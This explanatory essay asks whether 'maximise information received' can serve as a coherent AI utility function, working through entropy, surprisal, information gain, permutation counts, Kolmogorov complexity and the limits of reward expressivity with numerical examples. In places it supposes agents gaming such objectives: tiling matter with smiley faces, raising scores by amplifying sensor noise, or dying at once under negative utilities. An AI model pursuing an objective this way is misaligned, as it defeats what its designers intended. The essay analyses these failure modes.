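# Information maximisation as an objective for an AI system: whether it is coherent and how it relates to other proposed utility functions

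## What is the proposal, and what does one need to know to judge it?

Information maximisation is the proposal that an artificial intelligence should have one final goal, to take in as much information as possible. Everything else it did, from building telescopes to talking with people, would matter only as a means to that goal. In one informal version, the goal is to "maximise the permutations of information received". The closest academic proposal is in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, where Orseau et al. define an agent whose goal is to gather as much information about an unknown world as it can.

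A goal of this kind is a candidate utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number whose expected value the agent maximises. Most candidates measure something in the world, such as human happiness or a factory's output. Information maximisation measures something about the information passing between the world and the agent, which makes it unusually easy to state and to misread.

### The appeal

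Information maximisation is attractive partly because it seems to spare the designer from listing human values and settling the trade-offs between them. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, made a related complaint that machines that learn from rewards are never fully autonomous, because some "teacher" has to define the rewards. His alternative has no teacher and tries only to explore its whole world. Aslanides (2017), in *AIXIjs*, adds that knowledge is an objective quantity once the designer has fixed which hypotheses the agent considers and how much credence it starts with in each. This condition matters because two agents with different starting beliefs can get different amounts of knowledge from the same event.

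Orseau gives two more arguments in an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser 2013). The first is that an ordinary reward-seeking agent has to divide its time between using what it knows and looking for something better, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent only has to look. The second is that an agent cannot fake knowledge by tampering with its surroundings, because it already knows whatever it would put there. This argument depends heavily on what "knowledge" means, and it does not automatically apply to every sense of "information".

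In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should value only its progress over time in compressing what its senses have taken in. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on the difficulty of choosing goals for AI, he presented this as the best and most moral goal an AI could have. Compression here means finding a shorter description of data one already has, as when a law of planetary motion replaces a long table of positions. Schmidhuber expected such an AI to do science and make art.

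The last attraction is that an information maximiser seems to have a reason to preserve humanity and other life, because a world full of living, unpredictable things looks like a richer source of information than a dead one. Fortune (2023) quoted Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, defending a "maximally curious" AI on the ground that a superintelligence would find humanity more interesting than its absence. The forum essay *AI Needs Us?* argues that human lives may have no description much shorter than the lives themselves, in which case no model could fully replace them and an AI bent on learning would lose data by destroying them. The essay assumes that a superintelligence would care about learning and does not propose building that goal in. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, another forum essay, assumes even less, arguing that a superintelligence with any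 goal at all needs exposure to complexity to grow more intelligent. But complexity is then only a means to that growth, so the superintelligence would have no reason to preserve it once it was no longer needed.

### The agent and its loop

Theorists study goals like this one with a simplified model of an agent. At each time step, the agent takes an action and its environment returns a percept. The percept is everything the agent receives at that step, such as a camera frame or a line of text. The history is the full sequence of actions and percepts so far. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) models the environment as a function that assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. The agent never sees the underlying state of the world and must infer it from percepts.

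The model also places the agent outside its environment, so nothing in the world can alter the program that chooses its actions. Aslanides points out that a real agent would be part of the world it acts on. This simplification matters little in a board game but more for a machine that could rebuild its own sensors.

In reinforcement learning, the standard method of training agents by trial and error, each percept consists of an observation and a reward. The reward is a number, and the agent tries to collect as much of it as possible over time. A utility function also gives the agent a number to maximise, but the agent computes this number itself instead of receiving it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines a utility function as a function from histories to numbers between 0 and 1, which the agent can apply to its own history. Reward is then the special case in which the utility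 function returns the latest reward in the history.

In either case the agent chooses the policy, or rule for acting, with the highest expected total utility. Because the future may have no end, theorists usually give later utilities less and less weight, so that the total stays finite and the agent can compare one endless future with another. For example, if each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, a utility of 1 per step adds up to 10.

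An information maximiser needs no reward channel. It has to work out for itself how informative each percept was, which requires a prior estimate of how likely that percept was.

### Hypotheses and their mixture

A Bayesian agent has such a view. It holds a set of hypotheses about its environment and gives each a weight, its credence that the hypothesis is true. To predict the next percept it averages the predictions of all the hypotheses by weight. This average is the mixture. In symbols, if w(ν) is the credence in hypothesis ν, and ν(e) is the probability that ν gives to percept e, then the mixture ξ gives e the probability

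ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e), summed over all hypotheses ν.

When a percept e arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis ν by ν(e)/ξ(e). Hypotheses that gave e a higher probability than the weighted average ξ(e) gain weight, and those that gave it a lower probability lose weight.

An agent watching a coin might have two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it lands heads nine times in ten, and give each a credence of one half. Its mixture gives heads a probability of ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.7. The agent's credence in the biased coin rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9/0.7, or about 0.643, if the coin lands heads, and drops to about 0.167 if it lands tails.

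The scheme also applies beyond coins. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter devised, applies it to every environment that a computer program could generate, and gives more initial weight to those with shorter programs. An environment whose shortest program has K bits starts with a weight of 2 to the power −K. No machine can compute these weights exactly, so AIXI is a theoretical limit rather than a design. The theory also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, which may well not hold for real agents. A hypothesis that starts with zero credence stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule updates a credence by multiplying it.

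### Four measures of information

Given a mixture, we can calculate how much information the agent received. There are several ways to do this, and they give different answers for the same coin flip.

**Surprisal**, measured in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what it then saw. An event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. For the agent above, heads has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.7, or 0.515 bits, and tails, which the agent expected less, has 1.737 bits.

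**Entropy** is the average surprisal of a source, with each outcome weighted by its probability p:

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

A fair coin has an entropy of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit, the most a coin can have. A 90/10 coin has 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. Its entropy is lower because tails, though very surprising, are rare, and heads are hardly surprising. The tutorial *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026) also describes entropy in more practical terms, as the smallest average number of bits that can represent an outcome without loss. A good code could therefore compress a long record of 90/10 flips to a little under half its original length, while a record of fair flips would not shrink.

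**Mutual information** measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is the entropy of the first minus the average entropy that remains once the second is known, and swapping the two gives the same result. Two unrelated coins have zero mutual information, however random each is. For the watching agent, the two things are the flip and the type of coin. Before the flip, the agent's prediction of 70% heads has an entropy of 0.881 bits. If the agent knew which coin it had, the entropy of the flip would be 1 bit for the fair coin and 0.469 bits for the biased one, an average of 0.734. The difference, 0.147 bits, is how much the agent can expect to learn about the coin from one flip.

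**Information gain** measures the same relationship one percept at a time. Aslanides and colleagues define it as the entropy of the agent's credences before the percept minus their entropy afterwards. With two equally likely hypotheses, the agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Heads reduces this to 0.940 bits, a gain of 0.060, and tails reduces it to 0.650 bits, a gain of 0.350. Since the agent expects heads 70% of the time, its expected gain is 0.7 × 0.060 + 0.3 × 0.350 = 0.147 bits, which equals the mutual information between the flip and the coin.

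| Result of the flip | Probability under the mixture | Surprisal (bits) | Credence in the biased coin afterwards | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.7 | 0.515 | 0.643 | 0.060 |
| Tails | 0.3 | 1.737 | 0.167 | 0.350 |
| Average | – | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.147 |

The flip therefore gives the agent an average of 0.881 bits of surprisal but only 0.147 bits of information gain. The other 0.734 bits come from the coin's own randomness, which would remain even if the agent knew which coin it was watching. Aslanides and colleagues make the general point that a percept can look improbable either because the agent is uncertain which hypothesis is true or because the environment is noisy, and that the mixture combines the two. An agent already certain that the coin is fair gets 1 bit of surprisal from every flip and no information gain.

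Information gain, measured as the fall in uncertainty, can be negative even when the agent has plainly learned something. Suppose the agent had started out 90% sure that the coin was biased and then saw tails. Its credence would fall to 0.643 and its uncertainty would rise from 0.469 to 0.940 bits, giving a negative gain. An alternative definition uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new credences lie from the old ones and is never negative. It gives about 0.344 bits for that flip. The two definitions can give different values for a single percept but have the same expected value under the mixture, so an agent choosing its next observation by expected gain would choose the same one under either.

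### Three meanings of "coherent"

People who ask whether information maximisation is a coherent goal may be asking any of three questions, and answering yes to one does little to answer the others.

Readers may want to know whether anyone can write the goal as a definite formula. "Make the world better" is not yet definite enough, because two people could compute different scores for the same history without either making a mistake. A definite formula has to specify what it counts and, if it uses probabilities, whose they are.

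A second meaning comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The theory ranks lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes, by their expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out the four conditions, or axioms, that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern placed on preferences in 1944. Completeness requires the agent to be able to compare any two lotteries. Transitivity rules out preferences that run in a circle. Continuity requires that if one lottery ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence requires that the agent rank lottery A at least as high as lottery B if and only if, for every third lottery C and every probability p above zero,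 it ranks a p chance of A (and otherwise C) at least as high as a p chance of B (and otherwise C).

For example, an agent that prefers an hour with a telescope to an hour with a microscope should still prefer the telescope when a coin toss decides whether it gets its choice or a day in the library. The library is the same either way, so it should not affect the ranking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet all four conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. That function assigns values to outcomes, and probabilities are used only to weight those values. An information measure used as a utility function would have to assign values to outcomes in the same way, but information measures are themselves calculated from probabilities.

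The third meaning, which proposers usually care about most, is that an agent pursuing the goal would bring about what they had in mind. A goal can pass the other two tests and fail this one. *Unforeseen maximum* gives the example of someone who tells an AI to produce smiles, expecting it to make people happy. Smiles can be counted, and a count can rank outcomes consistently, but the AI could score far higher by turning all the matter within reach into microscopic smiling faces. Schmidhuber's case for compression similarly combines a simple quantity with a picture of the science and art that would increase it. It is easy to check that science and art increase the quantity, but one also has to ask whether anything else would increase it more, including options the proposer would never have thought to look for.

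## What number could "the permutations of information received" stand for?

The phrase "maximise the permutations of information received" does not name a definite quantity. A permutation is usually an ordering of a set of things, so the most literal reading is the number of ways to reorder the symbols that the agent has received. The phrase might instead mean the number of messages that could have arrived, or the number of futures still open to the agent. Permutation entropy and Kolmogorov complexity, two established measures from other fields, are also candidates.

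### Orderings of the symbols received

Suppose the agent has received n symbols, of which n₁ are of one kind, n₂ of another, and so on. The number of distinct orderings is

n!/(n₁! n₂! …),

where n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. The top of the fraction counts every way to arrange n separate items, and dividing by the bottom removes the duplicates that come from swapping identical symbols.

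Ten A's have only one ordering, five A's and five B's have 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252, and ten different symbols have 10! = 3,628,800. These counts grow so fast that it is easier to work with their base-2 logarithms, which are 0, 7.98 and 21.8 bits. But "the permutations of information received" could mean either the count or its logarithm, and an agent that takes gambles will behave differently depending on which it maximises. Suppose it can have the 252 orderings for certain, or a 1-in-10,000 chance of the 3,628,800 with ten A's otherwise. It would take the gamble if it maximised the expected count, which is about 364, but not if it maximised the expected logarithm, which is only 0.002 bits.

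Physicists have used this count since the nineteenth century. In an 1877 paper, published in English as *Translation of Ludwig Boltzmann’s Paper* (2015), Boltzmann imagined seven gas molecules sharing seven units of energy. There is only one arrangement in which every molecule has one unit, but there are 420 in which three have none, two have one, one has two and one has three, more than for any other division of the energy. Boltzmann took the division with the most arrangements to be the most probable and identified it with thermal equilibrium, so in this sense a gas left undisturbed maximises its permutations. He called the logarithm of this largest count the "permutability measure" and showed that it matches thermodynamic entropy, apart from a constant factor and an added constant.

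The count also leads to the entropy of information theory. For large k, Stirling's approximation replaces log₂ k! with k log₂ k − k log₂ e. If we apply it to every factorial in the formula, the terms containing e cancel, because n₁, n₂ and the rest add up to n. That leaves

log₂(n!/(n₁! n₂! …)) ≈ n log₂ n − Σ nᵢ log₂ nᵢ = −n Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ = nH,

where pᵢ = nᵢ/n is the frequency of each symbol and H is the entropy of those frequencies.

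For five A's and five B's, the exact logarithm is 7.98 bits and nH is 10. For fifty of each the figures are 96.3 and 100, and for five hundred of each they are 994.7 and 1,000. The exact figure is lower because it covers only strings with equal numbers of A's and B's, which make up about 8% of all hundred-letter strings of A and B. The approximation is poor when each symbol occurs only once or twice. For ten different symbols it gives 33.2 bits instead of 21.8. But for a long stream from a limited alphabet, maximising the number of orderings is practically the same as maximising its length times the entropy of its symbol frequencies.

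Biologists divide the logarithm by n to get the Brillouin index, a measure of how varied a collection is. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* applies it to the regions of the spine, and *Measuring effects of ivermectin-treated cattle on potential malaria vectors in Vietnam* applies it to mosquito catches. The index is zero if all the mosquitoes belong to one species and highest if they all belong to different ones. This is a sensible way to describe a catch of mosquitoes because, unlike an agent's percepts, the catch has no meaningful order.

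### What the ordering count leaves out

A book and the same book with its letters shuffled have the same ordering count, because each letter appears the same number of times in both. Montemurro and Zanette (2011), in *Universal Entropy of Word Ordering Across Linguistic Families*, measured the effect of shuffling words. They calculated the entropy of 5,112 shuffled English texts from the ordering count and got an average of 9.1 bits per word. For the unshuffled texts, they used a method based on data compression, which can exploit grammar and repeated phrases, and got 5.7 bits. Word order therefore made each word 3.4 bits more predictable on average. The difference was 3.0 to 3.6 bits in the other seven languages they studied, which included Finnish, Chinese and Sumerian.

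An agent that maximised the ordering count would be indifferent between a library and the same library with its words shuffled. Switching to an entropy measure that accounts for word order would make things worse, because the shuffled library would score higher.

With a fixed alphabet, the ordering count is highest when all symbols are equally common. Random letters are close to equally common, so they score higher than English, which uses *e* far more often than *z*. But a stream that alternates between A and B also reaches the maximum for two letters, so a stream can score high and still be easy to predict.

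The score also depends on what the designer counts as one symbol. ABABABABAB has 252 orderings if the symbols are single letters, but only one if the symbols are pairs, because it is then five copies of AB.

A finer sensor can also raise the score. Ten thermometer readings of 20 degrees have one ordering. Ten slightly different readings from a more precise thermometer have 3,628,800, even if the extra digits are only electrical noise. *Translation of Ludwig Boltzmann's Paper* contains a count that also depends on resolution. Boltzmann divides a continuous range of energies into small intervals of width ε, and his formula contains the term n ln ε, so halving ε adds one bit per molecule to the logarithm of the count. He could drop this term because he used the same ε for every distribution he compared, but an agent that can rebuild its sensors has no fixed ε. In a long record, it could gain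 up to one bit per reading each time it doubled its resolution, without learning anything.

### Sequences that could have been received

Perhaps "permutations" means all the messages that might have arrived, including those that did not. Kolmogorov's *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968) begins with a measure of this kind. Learning which of N possible values something took conveys log₂ N bits, and no probabilities are needed.

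An agent that receives ten symbols from a two-letter alphabet could have received any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, so it scores log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits whichever one arrives. It scores as much from a blank screen as from a film, provided the screen could have shown the film. Because the score depends on the channel and not on the message, the agent can raise it only by getting more channels, better channels or more time.

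It is also unclear what "could have" covers. Kolmogorov reports an estimate of how many Russian texts one could write with the words in a standard dictionary, subject only to correct grammar, which is equivalent to about 1.9 bits per character. Experiments in which people guessed how literary texts would continue gave upper estimates of 0.9 to 1.4 bits. He thought the lower figure was natural because literature has to do more than be grammatical. He also doubted whether it was reasonable to place *War and Peace* in a set of "possible novels".

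If the set contains only messages with particular letter frequencies, the logarithm of its size again approaches n times the entropy of those frequencies. The highest entropy the chosen set of messages allows is log₂ N, and the entropy is lower if the designer gives the messages unequal probabilities.

### Histories still reachable

The goal might be to keep as many future histories as possible within reach, although the word "received" suggests the past. The informal essay *Maximizing Possible Futures* proposes a similar utility function as a basis for ethics. It credits the idea to the physicist Alex Wissner-Gross, who had proposed it as a model of intelligence.

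If an agent in a world without chance has ten steps left and two possible actions at each step, it has 1,024 possible futures when every sequence of actions leads to a different sequence of percepts. In a locked room where neither action changes what it perceives, it has only one. The count must cover percepts only, because if it included actions, the agent in the locked room would also score 1,024. The score measures what the agent is able to do, and an agent can keep many futures available without learning anything new.

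The count is much less useful in a world with chance, because a screen showing static can produce an enormous number of percept sequences whatever the agent does. A designer could weight the futures by probability and credit the agent only with differences its own actions make, which leads to a separate proposal called empowerment.

Counting also treats every difference between futures as equally important. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals. A raw count produces a ranking, but only after someone decides which futures differ enough to count separately.

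### Permutation entropy

*Permutation Entropy* (Bandt and Pompe, 2002) introduced a measure of how complex a series of numbers is. To calculate it, one slides a short window along the series and records only the rank order of the values inside. The permutation entropy is the entropy of the distribution of recorded rank orders.

Their example is the series 4, 7, 9, 10, 6, 11, 3. Of its six pairs of neighbours, four rise and two fall, which gives an entropy of −(4/6) log₂(4/6) − (2/6) log₂(2/6) = 0.918 bits. The series also has five triples of consecutive values. Two rise throughout (4, 7, 9 and 7, 9, 10), two peak in the middle and end at their lowest value (9, 10, 6 and 6, 11, 3), and one dips in the middle and ends at its highest (10, 6, 11). These frequencies of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 give an entropy of 1.522 bits, where the maximum for triples is log₂ 3! = 2.585 bits.

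Permutation entropy depends on the order in which the values arrived. The numbers 1 to 10 can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, but if they arrive in ascending order, their permutation entropy is zero. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change the measure, because the ranks stay the same. But it only makes sense for data with a natural ranking, such as temperatures or brightness levels.

Completely random series have the maximum permutation entropy. Bandt and Pompe tried the measure on a four-second recording of a man saying "permutation entropy measures complexity". The score was close to its maximum during the noise at the beginning and end and during unvoiced sounds, and it fell during voiced ones. This helps to find the voiced sounds in a recording, but an agent that maximised the score would prefer the noise. They also point out that a constant signal scores zero, but adding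 independent random noise, however faint, raises the score to the maximum. A camera with its lens cap on could therefore get a top score from the noise in its own electronics, if its readings were fine enough.

*Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) describes permutation entropy as Shannon's formula applied to rank patterns, and as a proxy for predictability. An agent that maximised it would therefore still be seeking entropy.

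### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov wanted a measure that would work for a single object such as *War and Peace*, without a set of alternatives or a probability for each. He used the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints the object and then stops, which is called the object's Kolmogorov complexity. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) explains that regular strings have low complexity, while random strings have a complexity about equal to their length. Switching to another programming language changes the result by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to give results within hundreds of bits of each other, a difference that hardly matters for a novel but makes the measure meaningless for a string of four digits.

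Kolmogorov complexity avoids some of the problems with the ordering count. A long alternation of A and B scores very low, because a short program can print it. A second copy of a book roughly doubles the logarithm of the ordering count but adds almost nothing to the Kolmogorov complexity, because a program can print the same text twice.

But random data still score highest. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that there are too few short programs to cover all the strings. Fewer than one in 1,024 strings of a given length has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. A million coin flips will therefore almost certainly score higher than an encyclopedia of a million bits.

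The agent also has no general way to calculate its score. It could try running every program, shortest first, until one printed the string, but some programs never stop and there is no general method for identifying them. DeDeo writes in *Inspiring, Enigmatic, Incomplete* that the measure "can never, in the end, be calculated".

Proving that a score is high is hard too. Finzi and colleagues cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that any given formal system of mathematics has a limit L, and the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above L, even though nearly all long strings do. They say L is often no more than a few thousand bits. A designer could know that a long random record almost certainly had high complexity, but could not prove it for that particular record.

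In practice, an agent could run a compression program and use the size of the compressed file as an upper bound. But a worse compressor would give a higher score. The bound can also be far too high. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key into a long stream that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, no efficient program can distinguish from a random one. The stream has low Kolmogorov complexity, because the generator and the key are enough to reproduce it, but a practical compressor without the key would hardly shrink it.

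For most strings, Kolmogorov complexity is close to the logarithm of the earlier counts. If a large set of N strings has a short description, almost all its members have a complexity close to log₂ N. The set of all million-letter strings with equal numbers of A's and B's has a short description, so almost all of these strings have a complexity close to the logarithm of the number of possible orderings. *Random noise increases Kolmogorov complexity and Hausdorff dimension* (2018) notes that one cannot compare the combinatorial, algorithmic and probabilistic measures directly, because they apply to sets, strings and random variables respectively, but that many results about one carry over to the others.

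Finzi and colleagues argue that a measure of what an observer can learn from data has to separate structure from randomness. Their measure, epiplexity, is based on the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a limit on computing time. That description includes both the model and whatever the model fails to predict, but epiplexity is the length of the model alone. For uniformly random data, the best model assigns every string the same probability, so it is very short and the epiplexity is close to zero. Photographs of animals with their pixels shuffled likewise have high entropy but almost nothing for a model to learn. Epiplexity is an alternative to counting permutations, as is logical depth, which concerns how long a short program has to run.

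### What the usable readings measure

| Reading | Can a machine calculate it? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Orderings of the symbols received | Yes, from the symbol counts | Approximately length times the entropy of symbol frequencies |
| Sequences that could have been received | Yes, if someone defines a set it can count | The highest entropy the set allows |
| Histories still reachable | In a small, known world; the number of branches can grow exponentially | The agent's options |
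| Permutation entropy | Yes, quickly | The entropy of rank patterns |
| Kolmogorov complexity | No, though compression gives an upper bound | The length of the shortest description |

The interpretations that a machine can use therefore measure either some form of entropy or the agent's options, and neither is knowledge. Two agents that have the same options and watch the same hundred coin flips get the same score on all five measures, even if one was already certain that the coin is fair and only the other could learn anything about it. A formula can distinguish them only if it includes what each agent believed before the flips.

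## Can information be written down as a reward or a utility function?

A score that depends on what an agent previously believed can still be an ordinary utility function if the designer fixes the agent's starting beliefs. Several measures of information can be written this way. Another natural candidate, the entropy of the outcomes that the agent's own policy produces, cannot, and no reward function can replace it.

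### Utility functions over histories

The standard framework is Orseau's utility agent, which Aslanides defines as a reinforcement learner with a bounded function of the history in place of the reward. In Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the agent values an action by considering every percept that might follow, weighted by its probability. For each percept, it adds the utility of the resulting history to the value of the best next action, which it calculates in the same way. A "horizon function" sets how much each future step counts.

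Ring and Orseau build four agents by changing only these two functions. Besides the reinforcement learner, they define a goal-seeking agent, which gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, and a prediction-seeking agent, which gets 1 each time it predicts the next percept correctly. Their knowledge-seeking agent has the utility −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the environments consistent with the history h. Its utility is therefore highest when its history rules out as much prior weight as possible.

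Aslanides and colleagues give three utilities of this kind for a single step. If ξ(e) is the mixture probability of the percept e that has just arrived, and H(w) is the entropy of the agent's credences, the utilities are

−ξ(e), −log₂ ξ(e), and H(w before e) − H(w after e).

Minus the probability and minus its logarithm define entropy-seeking agents, while the drop in entropy defines the information-seeking agent.

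Suppose an agent has ten equally credible hypotheses, each of which predicts every percept with certainty, and can run one of two tests. The even test has two possible results, and five hypotheses predict each. The uneven test has four possible results. Seven hypotheses predict one of them, and the other three each predict a different one of the remaining results.

| Utility | Expected value of the even test | Expected value of the uneven test |
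|---|---|---|
| Minus the mixture probability | −0.50 | −0.52 |
| Minus its logarithm | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| Drop in the entropy of beliefs | 1.00 | 1.36 |

An agent that used minus the probability would run the even test, while agents that used the logarithm or the entropy drop would run the uneven one. The logarithm and the entropy drop agree here because this example, unlike a coin flip, involves no randomness.

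Expected utility theory uses probabilities only to weight outcomes, whereas all three formulas also use them to score outcomes. These two uses are separate. Once the designer has fixed the hypotheses and the prior, Bayes' rule determines the agent's credences after any history, so anyone who has the history can calculate its score. For the agent that was unsure whether its coin was fair or biased towards heads, heads was worth 0.060 bits of information gain and tails 0.350. Someone who knows that the coin is fair would assign the same values to heads and tails, but would give tails a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.3 and so expect the agent to score 0.205 bits instead of 0.147.

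Ring and Orseau separate the weighting of futures from the scoring of histories when they define an informed version of each agent. Informed agents weight possible futures by their true probabilities, but the informed knowledge-seeker still scores its histories by the original prior.

The expected score is therefore a sum of fixed numbers weighted by probabilities. Any agent that ranks lotteries over histories by such a sum, with finite utilities, satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Independence holds because mixing two lotteries with the same third one multiplies both scores by the same probability and adds the same amount to each. However, surprisal has no upper limit, so an agent may have no best policy.

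In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove that agents like AIXI have an optimal policy for any continuous utility function over histories, a result that covers Orseau's entropy-seeking agents. They also address a case that simpler treatments avoid, in which some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite number of steps. If we interpret this as the agent's death, the utility function has to assign a value to histories that end there.

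This matters when the utility is minus the mixture probability, because that utility is never positive. If an agent gets 0 for every step after its death, it can do no better than to die at once. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Martin and colleagues on suicidal behaviour in agents whose rewards are all negative. Adding 1 to the utility of every step before death removes the incentive to die. It doesn't change the choices of an agent that is sure to live forever, because it adds the same total to every history.

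### The two-button case

Suppose an agent is in a room with two buttons, and it knows that button A always shows a red light and button B always shows a blue one. A designer who wants variety might score the agent's policy by the entropy of the colours it produces. Always pressing A scores 0 bits, and so does always pressing B, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them scores 1 bit.

No reward for colours can make an agent strictly prefer the coin. If red is worth r and blue is worth b, an agent that presses A with probability p expects

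pr + (1 − p)b.

This is a weighted average of r and b, so it can never exceed the larger of the two. At best, a designer can set r equal to b, which makes the agent indifferent between tossing the coin and pressing either button. The entropy, by contrast, rises from 0 when p is 0 to 1 bit when p is one half, then falls back to 0 when p is 1.

The preference for the coin breaks the independence axiom. Red for certain and blue for certain both score 0, so the agent ranks them equally. Under the axiom, replacing red with blue in any gamble should therefore make no difference to the agent. But if a gamble gives red half the time and blue otherwise, replacing red with blue leaves blue for certain, and the score falls from 1 bit to 0.

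This causes trouble when the agent has to act. Suppose the coin toss selects button A. Pressing A now has an entropy of 0, while tossing again has an entropy of 1 bit. An agent that rescores its options at this point will keep tossing and never press a button, even if each toss lowers its score by a tenth of a bit. The agent could avoid this by committing at the start and ignoring later scores, but it would then have to take actions it no longer ranked highest.

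A designer could instead assign utility to the coin toss itself, since a toss is an event that can appear in the history. That is a legitimate utility function, but it rewards tossing coins, so the agent could collect the reward by tossing a coin and then pressing A whatever the result.

Orseau's entropy-seeking agents have no preference for the coin. They calculate the probability of a percept given the chosen action, and an agent that knows the buttons is certain of red after A and of blue after B. Its surprisal is therefore 0 however it chooses. "Maximise entropy" can thus mean two different goals, and only the one that scores percepts by their surprisal given the action is a utility function.

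### Variety within one history

Perhaps the designer only wanted the agent to see a variety of colours, which could mean variety within each run or across many runs. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) distinguish the entropy of the states a policy visits over infinitely many runs from the average entropy within a single run. Convex reinforcement learning covers objectives that, like entropy, are curved functions of how often a policy visits each state. The distinction matters for these objectives because, unlike with an ordinary reward, averaging the visits and then scoring them can give a different result from scoring each run and then averaging the scores.

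The following table applies both measures to ten presses in the two-button room.

| Policy | Entropy of colours over endlessly many runs (bits) | Average entropy of colours within one run (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always press A | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin once, then press the same button ten times | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin before every press | 1 | 0.92 |
| Alternate between A and B | 1 | 1 |

An agent that tosses the coin once per run gets a perfect score over many runs, although each run contains only one colour. An agent that tosses before every press scores less than 1 bit within a run on average, because few runs contain exactly five of each colour. An agent that alternates colours always gets five of each, so it scores 1 bit in every run without any randomness.

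Mutti and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated world with three states and runs of six steps. The best policy for a single run was deterministic, used its memory of where it had been, and always visited the states equally often. The best policy for infinitely many runs chose at random in all three states, and some of its runs fell short of the maximum. They also prove that the loss from optimising for infinitely many runs when there will be only n has an upper limit proportional to 1/√n, so the mismatch matters most for an agent that gets a single run.

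The average entropy within a run is an ordinary utility function. Mutti and colleagues show this by treating each possible history as a separate state and giving the agent a single reward at the end, equal to the entropy of the complete history. This requires an enormous number of states. Even the two-button room has 1,024 possible colour sequences after ten presses, and the number doubles with each further press.

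This construction also works if "permutations" is read literally. The number of orderings of the symbols received depends only on the history, so its logarithm can serve as a utility function, even if it has other faults.

### What rewards can express

The two-button case is a small example of a general limit. A policy's occupancy measure records how often it takes each action in each state. According to *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the occupancy measures available to an agent form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. An ordinary reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so at least one corner achieves the highest score. In the two-button room, with a single press, the polytope is a line from "always A" to "always B".

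*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes entropy as a strictly concave function of the occupancy measure. A mixture of two different occupancy measures therefore has higher entropy than the average of their separate entropies, so the maximum can lie away from the corners of the set of occupancy measures. Strict concavity also makes the problem easier to solve, because the function has only one peak on that set.

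*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) states that concave objectives usually can't be written as expected sums of fixed rewards, and that the best policy may have to be random. Its algorithm therefore uses a "pseudo-reward" that changes with the policy. If the agent pressed A nine times in ten, the pseudo-reward for blue would be about 3.17 bits higher than for red, because blue would be rarer. If that difference were a fixed reward, the agent would switch entirely to B. With the pseudo-reward, blue's advantage shrinks as blue becomes more common and disappears at 50/50.

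Lin and colleagues also prove limits on how much experience such an algorithm needs in environments with a suitable mathematical structure. Their more efficient version needs about four times as many runs to halve the shortfall from the best score, apart from an error that depends on the chosen class of policies. This matches the rate for ordinary rewards. Engineers can therefore train an agent to maximise the entropy of its policy's outcomes, even though this goal is not an expected utility.

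In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study what tasks a Markov reward can express. Such a reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and they prove that some tasks of each kind have no Markov reward. They also give algorithms that efficiently determine whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment, and construct one if it does.

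In one of their cases, an agent visits two rooms, each with a left and a right button. The designer accepts any combination except pressing right in both, and wants all the acceptable combinations to count as equally good. If left-left and left-right earn the same total, the two buttons in the second room must have equal rewards. If left-left and right-left earn the same total, the two buttons in the first room must also have equal rewards. But then right-right earns the same total as the acceptable combinations.

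A reward with memory could handle this by deducting a point from any history with a right press in both rooms. Memory does not help with the two-button case, because the expected utility of histories is linear in their probabilities, just as the expected reward for colours is linear in the probabilities of the colours. Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, so their results do not cover this case.

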